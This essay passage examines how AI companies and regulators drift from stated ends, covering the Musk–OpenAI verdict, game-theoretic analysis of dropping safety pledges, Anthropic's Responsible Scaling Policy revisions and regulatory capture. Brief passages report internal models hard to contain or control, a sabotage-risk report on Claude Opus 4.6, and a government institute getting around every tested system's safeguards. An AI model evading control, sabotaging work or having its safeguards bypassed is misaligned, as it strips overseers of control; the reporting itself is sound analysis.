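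The 2022 plan does not alter this classification, because every announced revision begins as a private proposal, but it is evidence of what OpenAI's leaders wanted. On their own, they chose to end the nonprofit's control, and they kept the nonprofit in control after two attorneys general intervened. The foundation's present powers are therefore better evidence of the attorneys general's priorities than of the company's. If the safety committee ever stopped a profitable release, that would be much stronger evidence of the end OpenAI actually pursues.

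### What the jury decided

The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk wanted damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, Altman removed from the board, and the for-profit structure ended. His lawyer Steven Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was trying to hold back a competitor.

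On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed the deadline for both of his claims against OpenAI, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and for his claim that Microsoft had helped with the breach. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims.

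Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. He argued that the breach was not complete, or that he could not have known of it, until Microsoft invested in January 2023. OpenAI pointed to its creation of a for-profit company in 2019. To side with OpenAI, the jurors only had to conclude that any breach had occurred, and that Musk could have discovered it, before August 2021. The evidence for this was good. Musk had received the draft terms and the draft announcement, and in September 2020 he wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft".

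The verdict therefore gives some support to the view that OpenAI announced the 2019 change, at least to Musk. It is weaker evidence about smaller donors, who did not receive drafts from Altman. The jurors did not decide whether a charitable trust existed, or whether Altman and Brockman breached it or enriched themselves unjustly. The verdict also did not cover fraud, the claim for which Brockman's journal had mattered most in January.

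Both sides have claimed more than the jury decided. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive" and said the jury had found Musk's stories to be "not facts". Musk replied that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, and that only the date was in doubt. The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) published, supports neither claim, because the jurors answered questions only about the deadline.

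Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). His prospects looked poor, because the judge noted that the deadline depended on a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact. She also saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the verdict and had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Even if Musk won the appeal, he would still have to prove that his donations had created a charitable trust. The attorneys general were not parties to his case, so his missed deadline does not prevent them from enforcing the 2025 conditions.

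## Dropping a commitment because rivals may not keep it

OpenAI's leaders defended changing the company's structure by arguing that the mission needed more money. A developer can also defend dropping a promise by pointing to its rivals. It may still want AI to be safe and think the promise is a good one, but argue that keeping it when rivals don't would only let a less careful developer take the lead.

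This argument fits the threefold division badly. The managers can say what would break the promise, so they are not ignorant of what it requires, and they have not confused one end with another, because they know they are dropping it. Yet it seems harsh to call this a knowing deviation if dropping the promise makes AI safer. A lot depends on what each developer stands to gain or lose, which a simple game can make clearer.

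### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers have each promised not to train a dangerous model until they have safeguards for it. Each must decide whether to keep the promise without knowing what the other will do. Each number is the value of an outcome to the developer making the choice.

| | The other holds | The other drops |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 4 | 0 |
| Drop | 5 or 3 | 1 |

If a developer gets 5 by dropping the commitment alone, dropping it is the better choice, whatever the other developer does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the other holds, and 1 instead of 0 if the other drops. Both therefore drop and get 1 each, although they could have had 4 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to hold achieves nothing by itself, because each developer still gains 1 by breaking it. A fine of more than 1 for dropping would solve the problem, because holding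 would then always be the better choice.

If dropping alone is worth 3, the right choice depends on the probability p that the other developer holds. Holding yields 4p on average and dropping yields 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so holding is better whenever p is above one half. This game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Neither developer wants to drop its commitment if the other holds, but each is afraid of holding alone.

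An agreement can work in a stag hunt if the developers believe each other. Promises alone are weak evidence, as the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990. Even a developer that plans to drop the commitment would promise to hold, because it gets 3 if its rival holds and 1 if its rival drops. Inspectors who can check both developers are therefore more useful than a signed statement. Penalties can also be lighter than in a prisoner's dilemma. Without a fine, holding is worthwhile only if the rival is more than 50% likely to hold. A fine of 0.5 for dropping lowers that threshold to 25%.

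Even in a prisoner's dilemma, repeated rounds can give developers a reason to keep a commitment. Suppose each of two developers keeps it until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. The first to drop it gains 1 in that round but loses 3 in every later round, so dropping it brings no net gain if there is always at least a one-in-four chance of another round. This threat fails if the developers cannot see what each other is doing, or if a single lead could decide the race, as some people expect once AI builds its own successors.

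A developer that really puts public safety first should not be in a prisoner's dilemma, because it would rather have two careful developers than one careful and one careless, even if it could be the careless one. If it drops its commitment while expecting its rival to keep the same commitment, its operative end is probably to win.

The zero for holding alone is the most debatable number in the table. If a lone pause persuaded a government to act, holding alone might be worth 2, and then a developer in the stag hunt should hold regardless of what its rival does. A company can also lower this payoff itself, for instance by signing contracts it could not afford during a pause.

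### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, based loosely on American rules for handling dangerous biological materials. More capable models needed stricter safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build models outstripped its ability to put the required safeguards in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

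In a footnote, Anthropic said it would not count other companies' language models as part of the normal background of risk, because the fact that they posed a danger "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It foresaw substantially loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then it would consult governments and present its case in public as far as possible. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company wrote that it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and described the pause as perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

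The exception grew in October 2024 with the second version of the policy, as Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research institute, describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). Under that version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. The new exception came close to the excuse that the 2023 footnote had rejected. But in March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

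### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The main changes, drawn from the new text and from Williams and Freund's comparison, were these:

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that are not ready in time | Pause training or restrict release | No general commitment to pause |
| Stopping states from stealing a model | A commitment for more capable future models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
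| Models that can do AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, and the written case becomes a recommendation |
| Current protections against misuse for biological weapons | Required | Still required |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some unreleased models, and a public roadmap of non-binding goals |

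Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company will still delay its work in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could dramatically speed up research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it keeps a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic will wait, if necessary, until it can match their safety. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that others already pose similar risks, its board and its trust must approve the Risk Report.

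Anthropic's main reason was the fear, familiar from the stag hunt, of being the only one to keep the commitment. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It dropped the commitment because rivals might not match it in future, before keeping it had forced a pause that hurt the company.

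In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Meanwhile, governments had done little. The company added that the best defences against theft might be impossible for one developer, and cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called the highest security standard "currently not possible".

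Ambiguous test results are a weaker reason for dropping the pause than the incentive problem Williams and Freund describe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 already required the company to act as though a model had crossed the next threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Anthropic says it did this in practice. The ambiguity made it harder to persuade other companies and governments, but Anthropic still had a rule for its own models. Williams and Freund argue that costly consequences gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold.

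The timing adds to that worry. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but that it was getting harder to be confident of this. Two weeks later the company replaced that threshold with a higher one. By then, however, it had published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for such models whether or not they reached the original threshold.

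Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it. Later that month it gave the trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic said it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in cases the policy did not cover. The same version requires Anthropic to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance were to receive them. Anthropic explained that some information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company, but fewer people can now compare the public version with the full one.

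### The charge of a broken promise

Some of the harshest critics accept that the old policy was unworkable, but object that Anthropic had benefited from people's trust in it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects much of the dispute. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such criticism lazy. Hubinger has since maintained that he meant only that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change.

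Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, accused Anthropic of using the commitments to dismiss critics and to recruit people who cared about safety. He also thought it had used them to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more open to strict regulation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn and argued that it would help no one if Anthropic stopped training models. Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that the original text and many employees' statements had made the commitments look more "ironclad" than they were, and that this showed poor judgement, including his own. He agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment. But he saw the voluntary commitments as a trial of rules that governments might later adopt, and doubted that they had made regulation less likely.

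Thomas also disclosed that staff had been able to read early discussions of something like version 3.0 since January 2025. Anthropic kept describing its policy as a public commitment for another year. This does not prove that its leaders had already given up on the pause, because companies discuss many changes they never make, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved this one only shortly before its release. An investigator would want to know when the leaders stopped expecting to keep the commitment. If that was long before February 2026, the commitment was for show in the meantime.

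Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke its promises and that this will make future agreements between companies and governments harder. He still gives the company credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive as they studied the new reports and roadmap. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and preferred an honest change to a promise it would not keep. But they pointed out that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that other companies may copy the weaker commitment without the new reporting. They thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of spending on its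 safety goals.

They also noticed that the starting point had changed. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. In the stag hunt, the starting point determines whether two developers who are willing to cooperate actually do. If each holds until the other drops, both go on holding and get 4 each, but if each waits for the other to hold first, neither ever holds and they get 1 each.

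### Google's weapons pledge and OpenAI's clause

In 2018 Google's employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. That June the company published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the list in February 2025. In *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work*, published the same day, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two of Google's senior executives, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development. The new principles promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but the post did not mention that Google had dropped its pledge on weapons.

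Competition is a poor reason to drop a pledge not to build weapons. Anthropic's pause was meant to reduce the danger to the world, so its value depended partly on what other developers did. A pledge not to build weapons also limits a company's own conduct, much as a doctor may refuse to take part in executions even if another doctor will. Google's employees had objected to what their own work would help to do, and rivals' military contracts do not answer that objection. The executives' case for democratic leadership may be a good reason to want a different policy, but it is an argument for a new end, and Google should have said openly that it was giving up the old one.

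In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised first to confirm that the risks had changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

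This is a fairer way to make a conditional promise, because outsiders knew the condition in advance. But a rival with hardly any safeguards would set a very low standard for OpenAI to beat. If several companies adopted the same clause, each could lower its safeguards in response to the others and still truthfully claim to be more careful than the worst. The main protection against this is OpenAI's promise not to add meaningfully to the overall risk, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had kept that promise.

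### Doubts about the strongest internal models

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the report, the companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

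OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Employees' fears are not test results, and worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a journalist. Still, if either company releases one of these models, its managers will have been warned.

The reports also expose a problem with any agreement between rivals. Because very few people can see a training run, two developers could appear to keep their promises by holding back their strongest models while they go on racing internally. Anthropic's reply implies that this would not be safe.

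Six days later Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first major stage of building a model, from November until at least January (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require better security and alignment for its next generation of models than it had at the time. He described the delay as a precaution and not a response to any incident. Anthropic could extend the delay, and was moving more than 100 additional employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

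For a few weeks, then, Anthropic did roughly what it had stopped promising to do in February. This is better evidence of its willingness to slow down than the delayed release of its Mythos model, because this time Anthropic also held back training. The pause is also evidence about the zero payoff in the game. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a hypothetical scenario posted on LessWrong, imagined a pause costing the company perhaps $2 billion of its market value a day. When Anthropic announced its actual pause, its shares rose by about 7 percent. Holding alone for six weeks was evidently not a disaster, though investors may have been reacting to other news, and a pause long enough for rivals to win Anthropic's customers would cost far more.

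Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a unilateral pause could be worth much more. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei considers a general pause both infeasible and undesirable. They disagree largely about whether others would reciprocate restraint, and six weeks is too short to settle that.

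### Telling a revision from a deviation

Version 3.0 is an announced revision by the four questions. Anthropic's rules allowed its board to change the policy after consulting the trust, and the company published its reasons. But it gave outsiders no advance notice, publishing the new policy on the day it took effect. Good reasons and a public announcement are also easy to supply, because nearly every company can find a less careful rival. Three other signs help show whether the company still holds the end it professes.

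The companies differ in whether they stated beforehand what conduct by rivals would release them from a commitment. OpenAI did, so anyone relying on its safeguards knew what might weaken them, but Google did not. Anthropic stated a narrow condition in 2023 and a wider one in 2024, but version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy went beyond both. The 2024 condition required that another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous threshold without proper safeguards. Mowshowitz points out that under version 3.0 Anthropic is willing to reach the threshold first.

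A company that regrets having to race should also try to change its rivals' incentives. Williams and Freund thought in March that Anthropic was doing less of this than its own argument required, but it has done more since. In June it called for a way to slow or pause development if AI systems began improving themselves too fast for society to manage, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for a government regulator strong enough to stop or discourage companies from releasing models that could well cause a catastrophe. Amodei has proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a petition on pacing AI. The AI Daily Brief reported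 that it had over 1,100 signatures from staff at frontier developers.

These proposals would give every company, including Anthropic, more to lose by dropping a commitment. Asking for a law commits Anthropic to little while Congress seems unlikely to pass one, so the company's response to an actual bill will be better evidence of its intentions. The draft it gave to congressional offices, which would have overridden much state law, counts against the company.

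The last sign is whether the company would restore the commitment once rivals had changed. Google did not say what would lead it to restore its pledge on weapons. Anthropic put conditions in writing, but they are hard to meet. According to Amodei, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is close. The alternative condition requires strong safety arguments from every competitor with a highly capable model, so Anthropic is released from its duty to wait if even one of them lacks such arguments.

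Anthropic has also made its old promise harder to restore. In 2023 it committed to keeping its finances ready for a pause. That commitment is not among those in version 3.0, and since 2023 the company has agreed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. If it ever argues that it cannot afford to pause alone, an investigator should ask how much of the cost comes from its rivals and how much from its own contracts.

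## Regulators, safety institutes and the ends they serve

If developers drop promises because they expect their rivals to do the same, a public body could solve the problem by holding them all to one set of rules. But public bodies drift too. A regulator may come to serve the industry it oversees, which political scientists call capture. Its founders may have told it to both promote and police that industry, or a new government may give it a different job.

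### How regulators come to serve an industry

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate the railroads. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney, who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to have it abolished. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, although the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He also expected it to take the railroads' view more and more as it grew older.

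The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. An industry can use the state's power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes or fix prices. Consumers seldom stop it because each loses too little to make a fight worthwhile. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since the board was created in 1938.

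Stigler's most detailed example was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds on a truck that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, he found that limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. Together these factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. But road quality mattered because heavy trucks damage weak roads, and preventing that damage is in the public interest, so his figures don't show that regulation served only industries.

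Stigler's theory works best if officials and politicians trade favours. James Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) describes how honest officials can reach the same result. They tend to trust people who seem like themselves, defer to people with high status, and avoid disappointing people they meet often. An official who meets a bank's lawyer may have gone to the same law school, may know that she earns several times as much, and may see her again when they collect their children. In 2010, an employee of a large bank's existing regulator told one of the bank's executives, "No, I'm one of you," when the executive mistook the employee for a visitor from a new consumer protection agency.

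Kwak expects this kind of influence to matter most where the issues are complex and an agency has few people to work on them. That description fits AI fairly well. He admits that in most cases nobody will be able to prove the influence decided the outcome, because an official who agrees with the industry may simply have heard a good argument.

### What counts as proof of capture

Daniel Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that critics diagnose capture much too easily. By their definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

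1. Say what the public interest was, in a form that others could show to be mistaken.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry deliberately pushed for this, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

Olney's letter, which scholars have quoted for decades as evidence of capture, shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted. Stigler's method fails the third test because he proposed to deduce a law's real purpose from its effects. Every regulation makes somebody richer, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest to a proven American case, but they find the evidence of the airlines' intent incomplete.

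Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Suppose a safety rule would be worth 100 to the public without interference. If lobbying reduces its value to 60, the capture is weak and the public is still better off with the rule. If the rule ends up doing more harm than good, the capture is strong, and the public would do better to abolish or replace it. Capture can also mean that an industry gets rules weakened or left unenforced, which they call corrosive capture. Critics of AI companies have made both kinds of accusation. Some think the largest developers want licences that would keep small competitors out, and others think they want no binding rules at all.

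Carpenter and Moss consider deregulation less likely to count as capture if elected politicians carry it out openly, because voters can judge them for it. This resembles the test for an announced revision. But their test mainly concerns what the industry did, so it doesn't show whether regulators knew they were deviating from their stated end. Officials who bend a rule in return for a job know this, but those who have absorbed an industry's outlook are sincerely pursuing a wrong end.

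A standard this demanding will miss some real cases, as its proponents acknowledge. It is the right standard for accusing a particular agency, but a government need not wait for proof before taking precautions, such as limiting how soon former officials may work for companies they regulated.

### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

The US Atomic Energy Commission had conflicting ends from the start of commercial nuclear power. In 1954 Congress told it both to encourage the industry and to regulate its safety. According to *Our History*, published by its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the older commission tried to protect the public without rules so strict that they would "inhibit the growth of the industry". It gave most of its attention and money to promoting nuclear power and making nuclear weapons.

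In the 1960s a growing number of critics accused the commission of being too lax about radiation limits, reactor safety, plant locations and the environment. By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. Supporters probably realised that a regulator nobody trusted was bad for the industry too. President Gerald Ford signed the law that split the commission on 11 October 1974. The NRC took over regulation, and another new agency took over energy research and development, which passed to the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

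The commission's founding law required it to promote nuclear power, so doing so was not drift. But Congress had not said how much safety the commission could give up for growth, so critics who thought it had struck the wrong balance had no agreed standard by which to prove it. Public benefit corporations have the same problem when they weigh profit against a public purpose.

The split gave the NRC a single end but did not make the agency good at pursuing it. In March 1979 an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania melted about half of a reactor's core. The NRC put much more weight on operator training and on severe accidents that begin with small equipment failures only after this accident.

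### Boeing's employees as the regulator's inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a clearer mandate than the nuclear commission, because Congress removed promoting air travel from its duties in 1996. But the FAA relied heavily on the industry's expertise. It authorised some Boeing employees to check on its behalf whether Boeing's designs met its rules.

In March 2017 the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Its new software, MCAS, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, based on a reading from a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

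The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote in 2020 after obtaining about 600,000 pages of records, blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA and called it the result of regulatory capture. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the responding employees who represented the FAA said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. In 2013 one such representative had agreed not to emphasise MCAS as a new function, because Boeing feared higher costs and stricter certification and pilot training requirements. The staff found no evidence that the representative told the FAA.

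Several FAA officials said that managers had also overruled the agency's own experts at Boeing's request. In a later survey of the agency's safety staff, 43 percent of respondents thought the FAA delegated too much certification work to industry.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general largely agreed that they had followed the established process, but also found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing aircraft, and its arrangement with Boeing did not give the company's inspectors enough independence.

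The evidence that the FAA was captured is mixed under Carpenter and Moss's test. Hardly anyone would dispute that the public has an interest in safe aircraft, and the overruling of experts is evidence that managers favoured Boeing when it asked them to. But Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate more work. Boeing also withheld crucial information from the agency, which is evidence against complete capture, because a company has little need to hide things from a regulator that is wholly on its side. Boeing seems to have partly captured the FAA and partly misled it.

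After the inquiry, Congress passed a bipartisan law to reform aircraft certification (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General’s Second Report*, 2021). The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. Two are still listed as open, including one to update the rule on adding new technology to existing aircraft.

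### How AI companies influence the people who oversee them

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen said that companies influenced policy by setting the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, 10 influence over academics, nine control of information, and seven companies' status. The experts worried most about a lack of rules, weak rules, and rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others. These are the experts' opinions, and they do not show that any company obtained the policy it wanted.

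Spending has grown since then. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, still far less than Meta. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million that year to support candidates who oppose strict state regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. In Brussels, the technology industry was spending about €151 million a year on lobbying by 2025, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory.

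The rival donations make capture harder to prove, since AI companies do not all want the same thing. Several large technology companies also failed to get a ban on state AI laws, which the US Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. In December President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. That is closer to corrosive capture, because the executive pursued by other means what the legislature had refused. But Trump is an elected president who had openly argued for a single national rule, so the industry's lobbying may have had little influence on him.

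People also move between companies and government. The British institute's chief scientist and chief technology officer both used to work at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft that autumn and said he would give the money to charity. An institute could hardly test advanced models without hiring people who have built them, and some of those people left the companies because they worried about safety. Kwak's argument can apply even if all of them are sincere, and it suggests asking how many of the people making decisions have never worked for a developer or hoped to.

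The institutes depend most on access to models. Neither the British nor the American institute has a statutory right to inspect a model before its release, so both rely on voluntary agreements. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and later confirmed to *Time* that it had shared the model with the British institute only after the release. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking the commitments it had made at Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments.

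An institute that cannot make a company hand over a model on time is weak, but it has not drifted, because it still aims to find the model's dangers. Weakness can lead to drift if staff soften their findings to keep a company's goodwill, much as organisations defer to a funder they cannot replace. Findings that embarrass the companies are one sign that this has not happened. In December 2025, for example, the British institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested.

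### The institutes' new names and remits

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute and said it would concentrate on security risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle argued that this would protect the public and help the government to "unleash AI and grow the economy". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said he was deeply concerned that the new remit left out bias.

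This was an announced revision. A minister with authority over the institute narrowed its task and said so, and the institute continued its main work of testing for dangerous capabilities. There was little debate beforehand, though, and people harmed by biased systems lost an official body that might have studied those systems.

The institute's position inside government is more worrying than its name, because it belongs to a department that also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. On the day of the renaming, that department announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of its models in public services. In July 2025 it signed a similar agreement with OpenAI that also covered possible investment in data centres. The department's ministers are responsible for both promotion and safety, as the Atomic Energy Commission was. The governing Labour party promised in its 2024 manifesto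 to introduce binding regulation for the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by late 2026. If it has given up that promise without saying so, the government has drifted from its stated ends, rather than the institute.

The American change was larger. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and that the renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation would no longer limit innovators in this way. The center would still test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but he also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

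Critics saw this as abandoning safety. *Wired* had reported in March 2025 that new instructions to the institute's research partners no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness, and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias" and to economic competitiveness. The government had not announced them, so for about three months the details of the institute's work may have differed from its public description. The general direction was public, however, because the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump did so on his first day in office. Voters had the chance to reject this, so Carpenter and Moss would be slow to call it capture.

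The new remit can still cause drift later, because the center now both tests models and defends American companies abroad. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. The finding may well have been right, but the center's duty to defend American companies gave it an obvious reason to want this result. Other governments may therefore trust the finding less than if it had come from a body that only tests models.

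### The summits' changing themes

The international AI summits changed in a similar way, although no single government controlled them. Each host chose the theme:

| Summit | Main theme | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognised a potential for catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Companies promised to publish safety frameworks |
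| Paris, February 2025 | Action, including jobs, public services and the environment | The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Impact, under the headings people, planet and progress | India put access and economic development at the centre |

France argued that the earlier summits had dealt with too few of AI's effects, and India wanted poorer countries to share in AI's benefits. Both are good reasons for a summit, and both governments announced their themes well in advance. Britain said it refused to sign the Paris declaration because the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry.

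Critics thought the new themes pushed the original one aside. Dario Amodei called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted the next one to give more attention to the speed of progress and to security. He runs a company that would gain influence from such a discussion, but others made the same complaint. France announced €109 billion of planned investment in AI at the summit, and the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion. Governments that use a summit to attract investors are less likely to discuss when to halt those investors' projects.

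The summit series is better described as too weak to keep to any end for long than as having drifted. It had no charter or permanent staff, each host could redefine it, and nobody was obliged to continue the work begun at Bletchley Park. This weakened the promises companies made in Seoul, because nobody at later summits had a duty to check whether the signatories had kept them.

### Delays to the EU's AI Act

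The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets credit, were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A European Commission spokesman said there would be no pause or grace period, but on 19 November the Commission proposed delaying the rules.

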